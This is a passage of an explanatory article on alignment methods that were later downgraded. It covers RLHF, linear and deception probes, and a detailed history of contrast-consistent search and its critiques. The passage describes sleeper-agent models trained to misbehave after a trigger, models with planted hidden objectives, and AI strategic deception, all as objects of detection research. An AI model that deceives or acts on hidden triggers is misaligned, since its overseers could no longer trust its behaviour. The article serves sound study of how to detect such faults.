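# Alignment methods that looked promising and were later downgraded

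## What counts as a reversal, and why early verdicts can be wrong

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Some of its methods shape a model's behaviour during training, and others check a finished model for faults such as dishonesty or hidden goals. Researchers were enthusiastic about several of these methods but thought much less of them after closer tests. Six cases are documented well enough to follow: contrast-consistent search, a way of looking inside a model for what it treats as true; sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into what researchers hope are separate concepts; adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them; debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge; machine unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge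 from a model; and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

### Training a model and checking it

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model until the second scores its answers highly. The model usually becomes more helpful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but it is harder to tell what else it has learned. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a model can produce the answers people like without holding the values behind them. In that case, good answers are weak evidence of good alignment.

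That is one reason why many checking methods look inside the model. A neural network turns its input into an output by computing long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and these numbers are its activations. One number in the list seldom matches one concept. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. So researchers look for patterns across the whole list, and the simplest tool for this is the linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

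score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the activations, and the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked favourable or hostile. If the probe then correctly sorts reviews that were not among those examples, the activations must carry information about the reviewer's opinion.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe a striking safety use of this tool. A "sleeper agent" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its input, for example a sign that the year is 2024 and not 2023, and to misbehave from then on. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for such models out of contrast pairs. A contrast pair is one question written twice, once with each of two opposite answers attached;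 here the question was whether the model was doing something dangerous, and the answers were yes and no. The researchers averaged the activations for the "yes" versions, averaged those for the "no" versions, and subtracted. The difference served as the probe's weights. It separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour had appeared in the data used to build it. (AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1.)

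Latent knowledge is information that a model has encoded internally, whether or not it appears in the output. A successful probe shows only that this information can be read from the model's internals. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour from what the model writes or computes.

### Baselines and unfamiliar data

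To judge a detector that scores 0.93, we need to know what a simpler method would have scored and whether the detector does as well on data from somewhere else. For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems. The researchers then tried a rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by which hospital system they came from. This rule scored 0.861, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images came from pneumonia cases, compared with only 1.2% of the National Institutes of Health images.

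The hospital rule is a baseline, a simpler or cheaper method that a new one must beat to be worth using. The network did beat it, but by far less than a reader would assume from the 0.931 alone. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, the network's score fell to 0.815. This second check is an out-of-distribution test, which uses a different kind of data than the method was trained on. A plausible cause of the drop is that networks could identify the source hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, so a network could get much of its score by recognising the hospital without learning enough about lungs.

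Researchers too often skip strong baselines. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) describes an experiment where language models built simple methods for 36 prediction tasks from published studies. The simple method matched or beat the published deep-learning result on 12 of them. A comparison can also mislead when the baseline is tuned less carefully than the new method. For years, papers on metric learning, in which networks learn to measure how similar two items are, reported steady gains. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), those gains almost disappeared once researchers tuned the oldest method as carefully as the newest.

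A random baseline measures only how much the learned part of a method contributes. The researcher runs the same method with some learned part replaced by random values. In a famous neuroscience precedent from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time, which reported brain activity related to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to BERT, a language network, by setting all of its weights at random. A simple probe still predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. Anyone who had probed only the trained network would have wrongly attributed that part of the accuracy to training.

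Researchers can randomise either the network or the labels. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), scrambled the weights of image networks and checked whether maps meant to show which parts of a picture drove the network's decision changed. If such a map barely changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), kept the network intact and gave each word an arbitrary category, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 92% on the control would have a selectivity of five points, and its 97% would be poor evidence about the network.

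Alignment methods need out-of-distribution tests. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five deception probes on 306 true facts. They instructed the model to be either honest or deceptive, prefilled its response with the opening words of a fact, and applied the probes only to the activations over those words. The words were identical in both conditions, so any difference in activations had to come from the instruction. But a high score on held-out facts could not show whether a probe had learned to recognise deception or only something correlated with it in the training data. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions on material unlike the training data, such as scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. They had in mind Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that earlier truthfulness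 probes failed even on negated statements.

### Why early verdicts rest on proxies

Zech and colleagues could check their network's answers against radiologists' reports, which recorded who appeared to have pneumonia. The correct answer used to check a method's output is called the ground truth, and alignment researchers often don't have it. They instead use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the property they care about but cannot measure. RLHF uses one, rewarding answers that people approve of in the hope that those answers are good. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) attributes the whole alignment problem to the gap between what developers want and the proxy they train the model on.

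Early verdicts can be wrong partly because many methods are meant for systems more capable than people, but researchers have to test them beforehand on weaker ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) looked for experiments whose results do not depend on assumptions that will fail later. They conceded that no single experiment deserves full trust while nobody knows what future models will be like. The position had not changed much by May 2026, when Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers could reliably test their solutions only on weaker-than-human models. Problems are easier to spot in such models because they often write out their bad intentions or misbehave in obvious ways. Developers also cannot responsibly test an advanced system by placing it where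 it could do serious harm.

The other difficulty would remain even if models stopped improving. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to get something. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. To tell which, one has to vary the situation, for example by making the owner visibly sceptical, and see whether the dog's behaviour changes. Language models are harder to judge because a model told to act as a liar may only be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so a statement that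 looks like a lie may be sincere.

A partial remedy is to train a fault into a model deliberately, so that researchers know what a method should find. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours planted in this way. In an earlier exercise, three of four teams found the objective that their colleagues had hidden in a model. But a planted fault is a proxy for one that arises on its own. Smith and colleagues ask whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or merely carries out a conditioned reflex. If it is a reflex, the 99% detector is good at finding planted reflexes, but how well it would detect a scheming model is unknown.

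Medicine has the best measurements of how badly a proxy can mislead. Doctors once gave certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer deaths. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* recounts two trials, in 1989 and 1992, in which the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more patients died. The error is usually less extreme. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials using a proxy as their main outcome overestimate a treatment's benefit by more than 40%. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for alignment methods while the final outcome can't be observed. Bowkis and colleagues see a further disadvantage. Most sciences correct their mistakes by trying again, whereas a mistaken judgement that an advanced AI is safe could lead to its deployment before anyone notices the mistake.

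### Defining a reversal

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) defines a medical reversal as a practice that randomised trials have found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. It examined 3,017 trials and found 396 reversals, or 13%. Alignment has neither the randomised trials nor an agreed standard of care, so it needs a looser definition. From here on, a reversal is a change in researchers' judgement of a method, from promising to refuted, less useful or narrower in use. The researchers must have put the new judgement in writing and given reasons. Replacing a method with a better one does not count. When a better drug replaces a good one, the old drug still works, and *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* distinguishes replacement from reversal for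 that reason.

Reversals vary in severity. In the most severe kind, a specific claim is shown to be false, as when the heart trials showed that those drugs did not save lives. In another kind, researchers decide that their time is better spent elsewhere, even if no claim was false. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, said they were "deprioritising" their own basic research on sparse autoencoders. A method's use may also narrow. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recommend something like this for deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, advising organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and match the probe to it. In their tests, a single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. Lastly, a method can regain some of its standing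 after a better version or a fairer test. The same method can go through several of these changes.

To compare cases, it helps to record the same four dates for each:

1. The first hopeful publication, which presented the method with evidence or an argument that it would help.
2. The first public objection, whether or not an experiment came with it.
3. The decisive test, meaning the experiment or argument that did most to change researchers' stated judgement.
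4. The change in what researchers do, when a team drops the method, redirects its work or limits the method to certain uses.

The intervals matter more than the dates. A long gap between the first and second dates suggests that nobody was looking hard or that doubters kept quiet. If the gap between the second and third is long, people knew of the problem but lacked the means or motive to settle it. The third date is the least certain, because a test looks decisive only in hindsight and researchers may disagree about which test it was. The fourth depends on somebody announcing the change, which teams seldom do when they quietly lose interest.

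### What authors claimed and what readers heard

A method's reputation can fall a long way even if its inventors wrote nothing false. Strong results spread more widely than careful ones. *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* traces the citations of seven studies of job strain and disease, and finds that each additional 10% of reported excess risk was associated with about 16 more citations in one database. The most-cited study had the lowest score for scientific quality.

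Overreading can also start inside a paper, when the conclusion is about something other than what was measured. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of treating a probe's ability to read a concept from activations as proof that the network computes with that concept. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should tie each claim about alignment to the level at which they gathered the evidence: the model by itself, a single response, a whole interaction with a user, or a deployed system. By that rule, the sleeper-agent result is a claim about particular models with a planted trigger. If a reader remembers it as "probes can catch deceptive AI", a later experiment may refute that broader claim without refuting the original.

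## Contrast-consistent search: looking for what a model knows without labels

A language model may have learned that a statement is false and still assert it. A model trained to imitate human writing can learn to repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to earn good ratings can learn to give wrong answers that raters don't catch. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argued that making models larger would probably not fix this by itself, because the problem comes from the training objective rather than a lack of ability. The paper proposed ignoring the model's output and looking for the truth in its activations.

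Researchers call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made it the subject of its first technical report, written by Christiano, Cotra and Xu in December 2021, and described it as central to alignment. The obvious approach is to train a reporter, a small addition to the model that answers questions about what the model knows, but people can only provide training answers that they know themselves. On those questions, an honest reporter does no better than one that predicts what a human would believe. The two reporters differ only where people are mistaken or ignorant, and nobody has labels there to tell them apart.

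Burns and colleagues wanted to find what a model knows without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Whatever a model knows should obey this rule, and they expected few other features in the model to obey it. Most of the later dispute was about that expectation.

### From a question to a probability

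CCS starts with a list of yes-no questions. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). For film reviews, the two endings can be "positive" and "negative" instead. The researcher runs both texts through the model, without changing it, and records the activations at the last word, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

The two lists of activations differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so the researcher tries to remove the first by normalising. This means averaging the activations of all the "Yes" texts, which gives μ⁺, and subtracting that average from each of them, then doing the same for the "No" texts:

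φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

(Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but found this less important.) Next comes a linear probe, with a function σ that squeezes its score into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The researcher reads p(x) as the probability that the text x is true. An ordinary probe would get its weights θ and constant b from labelled examples. CCS gets them by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the probe's outputs break certain rules. The loss for one question has two parts:

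consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5. The confidence loss penalizes this, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. It isn't enough by itself either, since a probe could satisfy it by always answering 0. CCS adds the two losses and averages the sum over all questions.

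Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, because the two numbers add up to slightly more than 1. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, so the total is 0.05. To get a single answer, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability of "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] = ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85

This is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes". Other outputs compare as follows:

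| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have the same loss and opposite answers. So CCS can sort questions into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways and kept the better score. This uses a little information from the test labels, and it means that no probe can score below 50%. They also described a way to tell which group is which without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the group it falls into would be the false one. Joining them with "or" gives a true statement, which would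 identify the true group in the same way. They said this was possible in principle but did not use it in their evaluations.

### The results of December 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, news topics, logical entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. Each dataset had equal numbers of the two answers. The main baseline was "calibrated zero-shot": ask the model the question directly, take the answer it considers more probable, and shift the threshold so that each answer comes up half the time. As a ceiling they trained a supervised probe, which saw the correct labels. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, the accuracies in per cent were:

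| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The headline result was that CCS was four points more accurate on average than simply asking the model. More than half of that gain came from T5, and without T5 the average gain would have been less than two points. CCS was also less sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the baseline.

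CCS was mainly meant to work when a model's output is false, so Burns and colleagues tried to make the outputs worse. They put a series of absurdly wrong answers, such as a human life expectancy of ten years, in front of each question. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS may have recovered what the model knew despite the false answers, but the researchers noted that correct answers in front of the question had a similar effect, so the preamble may have hurt the model because it was strange, not because it was wrong. The result also depended on which activations CCS used. With activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the part that writes the output, the wrong answers lowered CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%.

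There was better evidence that CCS finds something general. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others, including datasets with different answer words. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across tasks, slightly more than probes trained on each task separately. CCS is therefore unlikely to have learned only the quirks of a single dataset.

Burns and colleagues were fairly careful in interpreting this. They called the work an initial step and acknowledged that in practice CCS "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy". It could work only if the model was actively evaluating whether its input was true, and they did not know when that happens. They had not tested it on a model that was lying. Yet they announced a task-agnostic representation of the truth in one section heading and called truth a salient feature in another.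 In a companion post for alignment researchers, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, Burns (2022) went further and suggested that researchers might be able to recover superhuman beliefs from a model's representations. His plan depended on truth-like features being few enough to list, so that researchers could find out which one was the model's own view.

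CCS was well received at first. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted Burns and colleagues' paper as a poster for 2023. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, a team mostly from Google DeepMind, later wrote the most damaging critique, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). In a post published alongside the critique, they recalled that CCS had excited them and that they had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with it. Varma (2024), in a talk with the same title, described the team as "initially pretty optimistic". The person who selected their post for the forum's front page commented that people had often named CCS among the biggest recent advances in practical alignment, and that dozens wanted to start working on it.

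### Objections in the first year

Doubts appeared within weeks. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Huben suggested in December 2022 that language models might contain many truth-like features because they can play many roles, and that CCS might find any of them. Huben offered no experiment to support this, but anticipated much of what followed.

The first published experiments appeared in March 2023, in Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger thought the research direction was promising but felt that readers had been "a bit carried away". He reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. One finding in the method's favour was that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each. CCS was therefore finding some property that the datasets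 share, but it remained unknown whether that property was the model's belief.

Roger then measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights, a baseline the original paper lacked. They averaged 75% on some easy datasets. A random probe can beat 50% partly because the evaluation keeps the better of the two signs, and partly because true and false texts lie so far apart in these activations that many directions separate them to some degree. CCS still did better. One of its inventors replied under Roger's post that going from 75% to 95% is a large improvement because it cuts the error rate to a fifth, but agreed that future work should compare against random probes.

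In a second experiment, Roger tested whether the direction found by CCS was unique. He fitted a probe, then another whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and so on for 20 rounds. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. He concluded that there were at least 20 candidates for the model's "beliefs", and that choosing among them would take much more information than Burns had hoped.

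The inventor of CCS was not persuaded, and seems right that twenty directions need not be twenty different features. Suppose all true statements sit at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each axis separates them perfectly and is at right angles to the others, but there is only one distinction to find. Roger's own data supported this view. When he removed the single direction that connects the average true statement to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. A critic would need a probe whose classifications didn't match the truth to show that CCS could find something else, and those of Roger's 20 probes mostly did match.

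His measurements of the loss were more awkward for the theory behind CCS. A probe that gives the same output p to every text has a loss of

p² + (2p − 1)² = 5p² − 4p + 1

which is smallest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. On questions outside the training set, the trained CCS probes sometimes did worse than that. They would confidently rate both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, and still choose the right answer often enough to be accurate. So high accuracy did not show that the probe had found something that behaves like a probability of truth. Roger also found that a chart in the original paper, which showed the probe's outputs neatly divided, came from training data. The inventor acknowledged the omission and promised to fix it, but cared more about accuracy than loss. Because CCS needs no labels, researchers could always include the hard questions in the training data.

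In May 2023 Emmons pointed out that the original paper had already tried a much simpler method on the same contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues had subtracted the activations of x⁻ from those of x⁺ and applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. Farquhar and colleagues report that Emmons put this method at roughly 97 to 98% of CCS's performance. The averages in the original paper were 70.1% for PCA and 71.2% for CCS. Most of CCS's performance seemed to come from the contrast pairs, and the new loss, which had made CCS sound principled, added very little.

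Some algebra makes the closeness less surprising. Let u and v be the positions of φ̃(x⁺) and φ̃(x⁻) along some direction. Normalising has made both averages zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is

Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv]

where E means the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when u and v have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore looks for something similar to what CCS looks for, although nobody designed it around the logic of truth.

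Levinstein and Herrmann, whose finding about probes failing on negated statements came up earlier, also tested CCS in 2023. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the pair found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can never guarantee that a probe has identified the truth. Beliefs can be consistent without being true. Someone who thinks a film is good also thinks it is not bad, whether or not the film is any good, and someone who believes the Earth is flat can be as consistent as someone who believes it is round.

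### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues turned this argument into mathematics. Their first theorem concerns an arbitrary rule h that assigns either 0 or 1 to every question. The rule might be whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The theorem states that this probe has the best possible CCS loss and that its answers are exactly h. The proof is a substitution:

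consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min{h, 1 − h}]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

p̃ = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

Neither part of the loss can be negative, so a total of zero is the minimum. A perfect detector of truth has zero loss, and so does a perfect detector of even numbers of letters. (A real CCS probe can only approach zero, because σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1.)

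One might hope that imperfect probes are different, and that among these the loss does favour truth. The second theorem rules this out. It uses a corrected version of the loss, because the original has an odd bias towards low outputs: the confidence term rewards numbers near 0 and ignores numbers near 1. The corrected term is

[min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}]²

Given any probe p and any rule g, we can build a new probe by replacing both of p's outputs with 1 minus their value wherever its answer disagrees with g, and leaving the other outputs unchanged. The new probe answers every question as g does, and by the theorem its loss is exactly the same as p's.

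The earlier example, in which the outputs 0.9 and 0.2 give the answer "Yes", shows why. If g gives "No" for this question, the outputs become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 before the change and (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 after it. The corrected confidence loss is also 0.01 both times, because it is the square of the smallest of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and the change only reorders these four numbers. The total stays at 0.02. This holds for each question separately, so one can turn any set of answers into any other without changing the loss.

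These theorems refute the idea that the CCS loss is specific to knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence about what CCS does in practice. Both show that certain probes exist as mathematical functions, but a linear probe may be unable to compute these functions from a real model's activations, and even if it can, training may never arrive at them. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model, the starting weights and the optimisation procedure. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the burden of proof should lie with those who expect linear probes to find knowledge and little else. They still had to test empirically whether CCS ever settles on something other than the truth.

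### Five experiments

They tested T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of it with extra training in following instructions; and Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, a standard method for dividing data into groups, using random probes as a lower baseline and supervised probes as an upper baseline. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

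In the first experiment, the researchers asked for the sentiment of film reviews, as in the original work, but added the random word "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' accuracy at judging sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. The CCS seeds split into two groups, and a substantial number of them sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy. Supervised probes still worked well, so the activations still encoded sentiment, but it was no longer their most prominent feature. The effect varied between models and datasets. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, although some CCS seeds still learned the word.

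Real data don't look like this, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated after each review whether she thought it was positive or negative. Her opinions were random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times before the result was equally clear. This is close to the failure that ELK researchers fear, in which a probe tracks what some person believes instead of what is true. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a more mundane explanation fits the data equally well. The probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in Alice's statement.

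The third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the test question. The task was to choose which of two topics, such as company or animal, a short text was about. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she mislabeled because she dislikes capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics, so the errors were not a general failure of the probes. This is the most interesting of the five results and also the most fragile. PCA and k-means mostly kept giving the right answer. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with or without the anti-capitalist Alice, and on T5-11B the CCS probes seemed mainly to detect whether a text was about a company.

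In the fourth experiment, the researchers varied only the instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. One prompt asked whether an answer was true. Another added instructions, taken from earlier work, that a Professor Smith should read questions literally and avoid popular myths, and a third gave the same instructions without the professor. On Chinchilla, accuracy was lower with the plain prompt than with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. On the other models the differences were less systematic, and T5-11B mostly performed at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should not affect a detector of knowledge. A defender of CCS could answer that the instructions made the model evaluate the truth more actively, which Burns and colleagues had listed as a condition for the method to work. Even so, a user who doesn't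 know the right answers cannot tell which prompt gives the most accurate results.

The last experiment measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer, averaged over ten CCS seeds. If two methods are right 90% and 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions. CCS and PCA agreed more often than predicted in every case. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons, since PCA ignores the consistency of knowledge. Their conclusion is a little too strong, given the algebra above and because any two methods that tend to err on the same questions will agree more often than independent ones. Still, the result fits the view that CCS's special loss contributes little to its performance.

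### Replies to the critique

In a comment on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, one reader asked how CCS could learn a probe that detects "Banana". Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so such a probe should give them the same output, and the consistency loss would be high.

The answer in the thread was that the CCS probe learns a combination, outputting 1 for texts with "positive" and "Banana" and for texts with "negative" and "Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. The outputs within each pair are opposite, so the loss is zero. The averaged answer p̃ is 1 for every banana question and 0 for every shed question, just as in the first theorem. Normalising doesn't prevent this, because it removes only the direction that separates "positive" from "negative", and the model represents the combination along another direction. The claim surprised several people. One researcher thought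 it absurd and ran experiments to disprove it, but the results confirmed it.

Stronger normalisation would not obviously help. Whether the text "this review is positive" is true also depends on the combination of the review's sentiment and the final word. A procedure that removed all such combinations would remove information about truth as well as the combinations involving "banana".

Another commenter objected to the choice of Chinchilla, a base model trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. The commenter argued that such a model simulates the many people who wrote its training data and has no knowledge of its own to discover. One of Farquhar's co-authors agreed that this was a significant limitation of the experiments, but expected assistants and agents to contain simulated knowledge too. A third participant argued that even a base model needs a concept of reality. To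 continue a story in which children go to fetch cookies that their father has secretly eaten, the model must keep track of both what is in the kitchen and what the children believe. If so, a method like CCS has something to find, but the harder task is to distinguish the model's representation of reality from its representations of other people's beliefs.

Farquhar and colleagues disagreed most with the inventors about this last task. Burns had expected a short list of truth-like features, but Farquhar and colleagues expect a long one, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. They admit that they have no solid evidence for this. In one attempt to find evidence, they built a dataset of statements connected to a political stance with mistaken beliefs and looked for a probe that followed the stance. They found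 only inconsistent probes with low accuracy, and could not tell whether the cause was a bug, too weak a model or a wrong hypothesis. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a 90 to 95% chance of being true, and one gave it 75%.

### What changed and when

By December 2023 Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS would not be directly useful for alignment, and about 70% confident of the same for the wider family of unsupervised consistency-based methods. They named some things that would change their minds, such as evidence that a model stores its own knowledge differently from that of the people it simulates, or a convincing argument that only the model's own knowledge can satisfy a particular loss.

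The accuracies that Burns and colleagues published in 2022 still stand, but the explanation for them has not held up. CCS was supposed to work because few features other than truth are consistent under negation, and that was also the reason to trust it on questions nobody can check. Farquhar and colleagues thought contrast pairs might remain a useful tool, and the probe in the 2024 sleeper-agent detector was built with them.

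| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First hopeful publication | December 2022 | Burns and colleagues presented CCS |
| First public objection | December 2022 | Huben argued that there may be many truth-like features; Roger followed with experiments in March 2023 |
| Decisive test | December 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues published the theorems and the five experiments |
| Change in what researchers do | December 2023 | The same team reported that it had lost confidence in CCS after trying to build a deception detector with it |

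The third date is debatable. Anyone asking only whether the loss contributed much could have found out in May 2023, or on the day the paper came out, by comparing two rows of its results. But after the PCA comparison, both methods could still have been finding the truth. Only the banana and Alice experiments showed them finding something else. The last date marks one team's decision. Others kept trying to repair the approach, though Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, still found no method that worked reliably.

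## Later attempts to find a model's knowledge without labels

Researchers kept pursuing the goal of CCS after many had stopped trusting the method. Some repaired the probe, some built test models with deliberately planted faults, and others used a model's own predictions instead of probes. Much of the criticism of CCS also applies to this later work.

### Repairing the probe

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, started on a successor to CCS in spring 2023 with outside collaborators. Their method, VINC-S, looks for a direction w in the activations that does well on four criteria, which give it its name:

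- Variance: scores along the direction spread widely, which does the job of the confidence loss in CCS.
- Invariance: paraphrases of a statement get nearly the same score.
- Negative covariance: a statement and its negation get opposite scores.
- Supervision: if the researcher has some trusted labels, the average true statement lies far from the average false one.

Each criterion becomes a matrix, and the method maximises

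wᵀ(αV + βI + γN + δS)w

over all w of length 1, where the constants α to δ weight the four criteria. The solution is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix, which standard linear algebra finds directly. This removes a practical fault of CCS, whose results could vary a lot from run to run. The paraphrase criterion also adds a second property of truth to the rule about negation. But a person's opinion is just as stable under paraphrase, so it could not rule out a probe that tracks what Alice thinks.

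Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) addressed the banana problem directly in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Ordinary normalisation does not remove the combination of "Banana" with "positive" or "negative", because half of the "positive" texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed". If we normalised the banana texts separately, all the "positive" ones would share the same combination, and subtracting their average would remove it.

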